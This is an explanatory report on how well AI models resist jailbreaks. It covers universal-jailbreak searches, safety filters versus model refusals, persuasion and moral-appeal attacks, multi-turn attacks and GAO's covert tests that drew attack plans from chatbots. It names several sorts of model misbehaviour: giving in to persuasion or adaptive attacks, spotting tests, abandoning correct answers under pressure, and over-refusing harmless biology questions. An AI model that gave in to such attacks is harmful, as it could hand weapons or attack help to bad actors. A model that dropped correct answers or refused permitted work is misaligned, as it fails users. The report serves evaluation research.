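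The effect on jailbreak scores is uncertain. A model that refuses an attack because it looks like a test may also refuse the same text from a real attacker, and in that case the score would still be informative. The score would be misleading if the model relied on something found only in tests, such as artificial files, or if real attackers learned to write less suspicious prompts. The coding simulation was designed to find misbehaviour by the model rather than harmful requests by users, so its figures don't show how often GPT-6 recognises a jailbreak test.

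### Models that change after release

A model's refusals can change while its name stays the same. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes new versions of Sol and Luna, released for ChatGPT in August 2026 under the same names as the July models. Users of the coding tool Codex still had the July versions, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once. OpenAI tested the August versions at their lowest reasoning settings and again found jailbreak resistance comparable to that of recent predecessors.

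OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. The model then refuses many requests it would normally answer, so a single jailbreak score can't describe both settings.

SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly to catch changes of this kind. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline biology questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous requests.

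SecureBio traced the change to blocks imposed by Anthropic's interface, so the external filters had changed rather than the model's own refusals. This fits Anthropic's statement in November that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its safety classifiers. Most of the tracked models were stable, but xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of dangerous requests to refusing about 80% in a month, also because of changes in the blocks.

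Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier refused 46% of the dangerous requests in one test and 74% in a second. The model itself made all the refusals in the first test, but a filter made nearly all of them in the second. A later Gemini model that refused half of the requests would look better than the first result but worse than the second.

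## Do the most capable models resist best when developers are compared?

Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of capability, but it can show whether the most capable models are also the hardest to break. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran a large comparison of this kind, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), searching four flagship models for universal jailbreaks that would reliably get help with weapons or cyberattacks.

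### How FAR.AI searched

The researchers started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques put the harmful request inside a story or document, while others add pressure to comply, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

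The team wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 each for the chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber domains. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and the other half were openly malicious. An attack counted as successful only if three automated graders found that the answer complied, addressed the goal and contained enough of the harmful information.

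Trying every attack on every goal would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in three stages:

1. Try each attack on 8 goals per domain, and keep it for that domain if it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new goals, and keep those that work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining attacks on all 72 goals. An attack that works on at least 75% is a universal jailbreak for that domain.

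The first stage rejects few good attacks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of goals would pass it about 97% of the time.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

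The developers' models differed most clearly under the expert's attacks. More than three-quarters of these attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok and almost half did on Gemini, but none did on Claude or GPT. Longer thinking doesn't explain this, because FAR.AI ran the first stage with Claude and GPT at a medium reasoning setting and with Grok and Gemini at a high one.

The results are weaker evidence about capability. Even if Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two most capable of the four models, there would be a one-in-six chance that they would also be the two most robust by coincidence. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results did not depend on their newest models.

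Newer models didn't always resist jailbreaks better. FAR.AI's expert found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more against Grok 4.5 overall.

### What finding nothing can show

The costs for Grok and Gemini are what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That doesn't work when the number is zero, so the researchers used probability to estimate a lower bound. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance that n random ones would include none is

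(1 − p)^n

With n = 1,000, the chance of finding no combination that works falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. Finding none therefore rules out a share above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that share, an attacker trying combinations at random would need about 333 tries on average to find one that works. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing one combination gives the lower bound on the average cost, though a lucky attacker could spend much less.

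The $14,000 figure may also be too high for an attacker who tests efficiently. In the cost formula, an attacker first tries each combination on 8 requests, then runs the full test of 103 requests only on the combinations that pass. If almost none pass, the attacker needs about 8 requests per combination instead of 103. Timm and colleagues give the same bound of $14,200 with and without the short test, but by their formula, the bound with the short test should be closer to $1,100.

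The other costs also depend on the method. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok at $24 in cyber, its cheapest domain. The technical report also estimates the cost of finding just one universal jailbreak, counting near-copies of the same attack as a single weakness. By that method, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by either method, and both are cheaper to break than Claude and GPT, so the ranking is more reliable than the claim that costs differ more than a hundredfold.

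A model with no universal jailbreaks may still give harmful help often. When people checked 600 responses, the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If a jailbreak's true success rate is a, its measured rate would be about

0.764 × a + 0.023 × (1 − a)

A jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured success rate of 75%. One that worked on 90% of requests would measure about 69% and not count. This is only a rough guide, because the graders' error rate varies between attacks, but it applies to all four models. It makes the hundreds of jailbreaks found against Grok and Gemini more striking. It also means that finding none against Claude and GPT is weaker evidence that those models resist jailbreaks.

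FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which it considers especially effective against the most robust models. In its announcement, it describes the leaderboard as a floor and cautions that a good result doesn't show a model is safe.

### All four models recognised the harm

Timm and colleagues tested whether the weaker models failed because they didn't understand that the requests were dangerous. They asked each model to label all 360 goals as harmful or harmless, without answering them, and counted a blocked or refused attempt as "harmful". Of the 1,440 results, 1,439 were "harmful", and the exception came from Grok.

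Claude's perfect score is weak evidence about the model itself, because its filters blocked every goal that FAR.AI sent as a plain request. Gemini's and Grok's filters blocked none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks, so it was probably the models themselves that recognised almost all the goals as harmful. Both models still had universal jailbreaks in both domains.

They also refused nearly all the plain requests. FAR.AI sent each request ten times and counted a failure if any of the ten answers gave harmful help. Grok failed on 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini on one each, and Claude on none.

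The labelling test shows that all four models had the basic knowledge needed to refuse, but it used undisguised requests, so a model could pass it and still fail to recognise the same request inside a jailbreak. Yong and Bach's small reasoning models also labelled most harmful requests correctly and then answered them. In both cases, recognising harm was not enough to make a model robust.

### The model or the filters around it

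GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* separates safeguards in the model, such as safety training, from those around it, such as monitoring and access control. FAR.AI tested both together through the companies' APIs, as an outside attacker would. It also recorded how often the API rejected a plain request before the model wrote anything. The table averages results across the two kinds of goal.

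| Plain requests blocked | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok in every domain except biology, the only one where the models' filters blocked most plain requests. Their resistance there probably came from the filters. Grader error is a less likely explanation. The graders missed a third of the real successes in biology, more than in any other domain, but they also missed 27% in explosives, where FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for both models.

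Because of the blocks, FAR.AI's results can't show what Claude would have done on its own. Fable 5 may refuse very well even without the blocks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to interpret. Its interface rarely blocked plain requests about chemicals or explosives, yet no universal jailbreak worked in either domain. The model's own refusals could explain this, but so could filters that check the answer as the model writes it, which the table doesn't count. Filters are a plausible explanation because most of the biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests without filters worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had selected attacks that beat earlier models.

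Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of protection with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Timm and colleagues recommend filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's thinking or internal activations, and training that includes deliberative alignment. They didn't test the models with individual layers switched off, so they can't say how much each one contributes.

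The leaderboard also does not measure over-refusal, because all 360 goals are harmful. This matters for Claude in particular, since SecureBio later found that Anthropic's filters blocked many harmless and borderline biology questions to a newer Claude model.

Some testers, such as Ubicloud, try to exclude the effect of filters. Ubicloud removes any request that the provider blocked before the model saw it and reports those blocks separately. Suppose a provider blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 10 of the other 20. The whole system has stopped 90% of the requests, but the model's own refusal rate is 50%. That 50% may still understate how well the model refuses, because filters tend to catch the most obvious requests and leave the model the harder ones.

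When Ubicloud excluded blocked requests, open models matched its frontier baseline on standard safety benchmarks. Such benchmarks are often too easy to distinguish between good models, but the result suggests that part of the apparent advantage of leading closed models comes from their filters.

### Plotting refusals against intelligence

*Toward a safer future*, published in December 2026 by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models and plotted both the index and the refusal rate against each model's general intelligence score.

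The index combines four public tests with Artificial Analysis's own test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreaks. One public test is based on FORTRESS, Scale AI's set of 500 single-turn attacks by experienced red-teamers, which focuses on national security risks. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out topics where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

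Unlike FAR.AI, Artificial Analysis also sends harmless requests on the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the first. A model can't get a top score by refusing everything, but if two models make the same number of mistakes, the more cautious one will score higher. The plot that shows only refusal rates doesn't correct for over-refusal.

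Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters those include, and runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out. But the closed models are also more capable, so the plots are a poor test of whether capability itself helps. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best open-weight model at 46 on its Intelligence Index, 12 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

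Suppose every model, open or closed, refuses 80% of harmful requests on its own, and filters block half of the harmful requests that the closed models don't refuse. The open models would score 80% and the closed ones 90%. Because the closed models are more intelligent on average, a line fitted to score against intelligence would slope upwards, even though intelligence had no effect on any model's refusals.

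Comparing open models only with one another avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis also ranks them separately. Its launch article distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface. A fair test of capability among closed models would count only the models' own refusals and preferably compare models with similar safety training.

### Two models from one developer

The security company Gray Swan runs two jailbreak benchmarks, one on chemical and one on biological weapons, each covering 54 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how likely a single attack, of one or several turns, is to succeed. The tracker's two newest OpenAI results allow a comparison of models from the same release.

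| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Astra is the more capable of the two OpenAI models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists Sol at 57 points and Astra about five points higher. Astra was also harder to break on both benchmarks, which is what we would expect if capability makes safety training more effective.

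Two models can't establish a trend, though. If capability made no difference, the stronger model would still come out ahead about half the time. The two benchmarks aren't independent evidence either, since a model trained well against one kind of weapons request was probably trained well against the other. The gap between the two OpenAI models was also smaller than the gap between either of them and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

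A persistent attacker has a better chance of success than these small percentages. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of ten attempts at chemical misuse would succeed about 13% of the time against Astra, 21% against Sol and 44% against Gemini 4 Neon.

In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest, by contrast, the hardest model to break was probably not its developer's most capable. In November 2026, participants attacked 24 ranked models without knowing which was which. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. OpenAI had used the name Terra for a model below its flagship in the GPT-5.6 generation, and probably did so again. Participants also chose their own attacks, so the models did not all face the same ones.

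*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested ten commercial models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attack success rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small. These two models differ in capability as well as developer, so comparisons are more informative when the models are closer in capability or when the less capable one resists better.

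### When the attack lasts several turns

Conley and Chang's tests at Cisco include such cases. They sent 2,006 single-turn prompts to each of 15 closed models and also attacked the models in conversations where the attacker adapted to the replies. They aimed to test the models without the filters of a finished product. The table gives attack success rates for nine models.

| Model | Single turn | Several turns |
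|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

On single prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally robust. Over several turns, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on Claude. A low attack success rate on single prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist a persistent attacker.

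Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests used different prompts and subjects, and Cisco deliberately included many single prompts that were known to work. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% therefore reflects the change of test as well as the effect of persistence. Amazon's three Nova models did better over several turns, so the multi-turn test isn't simply a harder version of the single-turn one.

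The flagship model in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family was the least resistant to attacks over several turns. These succeeded 24.68% of the time against it, compared with 12.18% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.61% for GPT-5.4 Nano, the two smaller versions. With about 97 conversations per model, the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The flagship may have been better at following a long, indirect line of argument to the answer the attacker wanted, or OpenAI may have trained the smaller models to refuse more. Cisco didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

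Anthropic's models show no clear trend with size. All five had rates between 11.16% and 16.20%, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, at 13.53%, fell between the larger Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Haiku was also far more robust than Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, which had a 73.35% failure rate. Capability can't explain why a small model beat a flagship by 60 percentage points. Safety training is the most likely cause, though the tests can't rule out some filtering by the companies' interfaces.

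Conley and Chang also cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues that may explain why studies disagree. It found that scores on fixed sets of attacks rise closely with general capability, while scores against adaptive attacks are much less closely related to it. A comparison based only on fixed prompts could therefore make capability look more protective than it is. FAR.AI's attacks were all fixed in advance, as were the FORTRESS prompts used in part of the Safety Index.

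### A covert test of the finished products

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GAO testers got a feasible plan for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid from each product in under 12 hours. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), all four refused at first but complied as the testers continued.

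GAO assigned each product only one of the two scenarios and hid the products' names in its detailed results, so its results can't be used to rank them. GAO also ran its test before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI tested in July, became flagships. Even if both had tested the same models, the results would be compatible, because GAO's testers could adapt to each reply and needed only one usable plan, while FAR.AI's fixed attacks had to work on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

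## Does the resistance hold against moral argument and good-cause appeals?

Recent models do best on tests that mostly use text prepared in advance, such as optimised strings, ciphers and templates. People can also argue, plead or claim a good purpose. Such an appeal leaves the request readable and changes the apparent reason for it, so a more capable model has no disguise to see through. Its ability to understand the argument could even make it more vulnerable.

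### The 2024 persuasion study

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science research, including logical appeals, expert endorsement, emotional appeals and misrepresentation. They trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests using each technique. In a first test, GPT-3.5 refused all 42 plain requests but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked best, and threats generally worked poorly.

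The main test used 50 harmful requests and five models. In each trial, the researchers tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until one worked or they had tried them all. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table also shows results for GCG, whose optimised strings the researchers built on open models and reused on the closed ones.

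| Model | Persuasion, three trials | Optimised strings, three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4's resistance to attack strings didn't carry over to persuasion. It resisted every string, but persuasion led it to give harmful help with 44 of the 50 requests.

Zeng and colleagues also suggested that more capable models may be easier to persuade, because they are better at understanding persuasion and are more helpful. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT-4 had answered one more request than GPT-3.5 after three trials and one fewer after ten (92% against 94%). But the model that rewrote the requests was trained on prompts that had worked on GPT-3.5, which should have made GPT-3.5 look worse. GPT-4 still did about as badly, so its extra capability brought no visible protection.

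The Claude models don't fit the suggestion, which the researchers limited to model families that can be persuaded at all. The researchers thought Anthropic's training with AI feedback might explain the difference. However, they had not tuned their prompts to Claude, so a persuader who had practised on it might have done better. Other researchers had already got past Claude models' refusals with elaborate fictional scenes.

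### Persuasion against newer models

Later studies found the same weakness in other models. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports that persuasive rewriting made attacks more successful on all six open-weight models it tested, with gains of roughly 56% to 97%.

In *Moral Combat*, Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy (2026) tested purely moral appeals. Their automated system recast each refused request as serving a moral value and supported it with historical cases. On the same 50 requests Zeng and colleagues used, a single run succeeded 66% of the time with GPT-4.1, 90% with Llama 4 and 96% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Within five runs, the success rate reached 92% for GPT-4.1 and 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 4 and Grok-3. GPT-4.1 refused four requests every time, complied with 17 every time and was inconsistent on the other 29.

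These rates probably overstate how often the models complied. In every run, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the final answer from the tested model's reply and the historical material, and the run counted as a success if that answer wasn't a refusal. R1 had little safety training and could have complied where the tested model had refused. But R1 wrote the final answers for all five models, so GPT-4.1's lead is probably real. None of the five was a leading model by the time the study appeared in October 2026.

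Anthropic's recent models resisted persuasion much better, though some did so better than others. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of them with 7,826 harmful requests. One attack used Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method but allowed only one rewritten message per request. In another, a search attack, an attacking model kept revising the request in response to the replies. Five judge models from different companies graded the answers, and an answer counted as harmful only if at least four agreed.

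| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search guided by replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and stock role-play, almost never worked. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often as these disguises on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. A test that used only disguises would therefore have missed most of the remaining weakness in both models.

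Fable 5 resisted persuasion far better than the older Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, did worse than either. On requests about psychological manipulation, a single persuasive message succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. The decline probably isn't due only to Franco's use of a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, although Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers usually succeed more often. Among attempts that got any reply, the success rate of search rose only from 9.7% on Fable 5 to 12.1% on Fable 5.1, while that of persuasion rose from 0.7% to 9.5%.

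The improvement since 2024 is also smaller than it looks from the percentages, because Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 120 messages per request in three trials. If each message to Opus 4.8 had an independent 3.00% chance of success, 40 messages would get it to comply with about 70% of requests. The same calculation gives 16% for Fable 5 and 96% for Fable 5.1. The true figures would be lower, since some requests almost never succeed, but a patient persuader would clearly have a much higher success rate than those in the table.

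*PsychJail* (2026) points out that most persuasion studies use single messages, although people usually persuade one another in conversation. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) had reasoning models hold whole conversations with target models to get help with 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini often got very harmful answers from the more permissive targets, such as GPT-4o, within a few turns.

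It is less clear whether reasoning helps the model under attack. The best comparison is still Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, where multi-turn attacks worked much less often when reasoning was turned on. Those attacks mixed reframing with other tactics, so the result doesn't show how much reasoning helps against good-cause appeals.

### Does better understanding make a model easier to persuade?

Comparing one model across languages comes closer to testing whether persuasion requires understanding than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 does. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tried persuasive requests in several Indian languages on open models. The attacks worked better in languages the models handled well, such as English and Hindi, and the study attributes many of the low success rates in other languages to poor language ability rather than better safety. Developers probably do most of their safety training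 in English, which should have made the English attacks less successful. So a model does seem to need to understand an argument to be persuaded by it, just as it needs to understand a cipher to follow one.

A model that already understands an argument won't necessarily become easier to persuade as it improves further, though some studies of judgements other than refusals suggest it might. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to answers that 14 models had to score. Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini.

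In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models judged whether text was hateful and then faced attempts to change their answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.1% for robustness and the 72B version only 19.6%. Llama models scored 4.7% at 3B parameters and 7.2% at 70B, while GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, scored 88.2%. The paper concludes that training matters more than the number of parameters.

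Results from Anthropic's models support that conclusion for refusals. The same attacking model tried to persuade Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and it succeeded about one-seventh as often on Fable 5, the newer model. If understanding alone made models easier to persuade, Fable 5 should have been persuaded more often.

### Holding a correct answer under pressure

A model might also give way because it abandons its position whenever a user pushes back. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) measured this in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* with 700 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, history and general knowledge. Whenever a model answered correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order, including simple doubt, a suggested wrong answer, an emotional appeal, rudeness, a claim of expertise and a claim that most people disagreed.

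Their main score gives early rounds more weight:

score = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

Here s is 1 if the model is right in a given round and 0 if it is wrong. γ is between 0 and ½, so one early mistake counts for more than mistakes in all the later rounds combined.

Eight of the nine reasoning models, all but Claude 4.5, scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the one non-reasoning model used for comparison. The differences were modest, at 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. The table's last column is calculated from the study's counts of how often each model changed a correct answer.

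| Model | First answers correct | Correct under pressure, average | Correct answers abandoned at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40.4% |
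| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported |

Every model gave up some correct answers, though most later returned to them. Claude 4.5 gave the most correct answers at the start and abandoned them most often, so answering correctly and keeping that answer are different abilities. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 gave in more often than their predecessors. The study can't show that reasoning caused the other models' general advantage over GPT-4o, because GPT-4o was also older and differed from them in many ways.

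These results provide little direct evidence about refusals. Grok-4.1 scored highest and Claude 4.5 lowest, but Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often against Grok 4.1 Fast, even with reasoning on, than against Anthropic's models. The model versions may have differed between the tests, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if consistency on facts made refusals robust.

The tasks also differ in what information the user adds. Merely insisting that a correct answer is wrong adds none, so the model can work out the answer again, but a claim to be a doctor or a safety inspector may change what the right response is. Consistency isn't always good, either, since a model that has wrongly agreed to help should then refuse.

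Appeals to authority illustrate the difference. When Li and colleagues challenged models' answers to factual questions, claiming expertise was generally the least effective challenge, and suggesting a particular wrong answer was the most effective. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, an appeal to expert opinion reversed 97.5% of the models' verdicts on moral dilemmas. The studies used different models and wording, but a moral dilemma has no answer that a model can check, so the model may rely more on what the user says experts think.

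### The four GAO tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, describes covert tests in which a person kept talking to a finished product. GAO tested each of the four chatbots once, with two randomly assigned to the bombing scenario and two to the attack on the electrical grid.

According to Brinsa, the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts based on published research, but all the prompts failed. They then improvised, responding to what each chatbot had said. They had planned to give up on a product after 24 working hours, but every test took less than 12.

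GAO used what it calls common techniques to get past the chatbots' safeguards, which included refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. It didn't build a device, and safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step. According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that malicious actors following the plans "could have caused grave harm" to the country's security and economy.

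Four tests are too few to establish how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if each product had only a 50% chance of complying, all four would do so about 6% of the time. GAO also withheld its prompts, so readers can't tell how much the investigators relied on moral or good-cause appeals. All four companies say they have improved their products since the tests, but GAO hasn't reported testing them again.

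The difference between the results for prewritten and improvised prompts is more informative than the count of four. The products withstood known attacks but failed when someone adapted to their replies. Similarly, Anthropic's models withstood fixed disguises better than persuasion or search.

Company records show that a conversation can fail even when nearly every answer in it looks acceptable. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. GAO still obtained a plan it considered workable. According to FedScoop, one company told GAO that about a third of the replies to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. An attacker may need only a few bad answers, or may be able to combine answers that are harmless on their own.

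### Claims that a model cannot check

Kevin Walsh, a GAO official, told an interviewer that working out the morals or cause behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". No technology could fully remove this difficulty, because an honest user and a liar can type the same words. Zeng and colleagues give the example of detailed information about drug smuggling, which a police officer may need to prevent a crime and a smuggler may need to commit one.

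Probability shows how much a stated purpose should count. If h is the share of honest users among those asking a question, a the share of honest users who state a good purpose, and b the share of attackers who do, then

P(honest | stated purpose) = (h × a) ÷ (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

If attackers state a good purpose as often as honest users do, the claim doesn't help the model tell them apart. Suppose 99% of users are honest, 20% of honest users explain their good purpose, and 80% of attackers invent one. About 96% of the people who state a good purpose are then honest, compared with 99% of all users. The claim is a small warning sign, but refusing everyone who makes it would turn away about 25 honest users for every attacker.

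Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. A developer might reasonably accept 25 needless refusals to stop one attacker from getting instructions that could help kill many people, but the same policy would be absurd for a question about how burglars choose houses. A capable model could judge this better than a weak one by recognising how dangerous an answer would be and how well the stated purpose fits the details requested, though it still couldn't verify the purpose.

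Ignoring all context would remove the attacker's advantage but make the model less helpful. Zeng and colleagues tried a defence in which a second model reduced each message to its core request before GPT-4 saw it. After ten trials, persuasion worked on 92% of requests without the defence and on 2% with it. GPT-4's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10, because the summaries also removed details that ordinary users needed.

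A gentler defence, telling GPT-4 not to be easily persuaded, reduced the attack success rate to 38% and left the helpfulness score almost unchanged at 8.85. That score doesn't show whether the instruction made GPT-4 too suspicious, because a general test includes few sensitive questions from honest users. To measure this, researchers would have to pair each false good-cause appeal with a true one and count how many true ones the model rejects. XSTest can't be used for this because its questions are harmless no matter who asks them.

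Under OpenAI's safe-completion training, a police officer and a smuggler would both get a general account of smuggling but not a working plan. The smuggler gains nothing by inventing a purpose, but the officer loses detail that may be needed. Developers can give such professionals that detail only by verifying their identity outside the conversation. OpenAI already uses account information to restrict answers, applying a stricter GPT-6 Astra setting to high-risk accounts.
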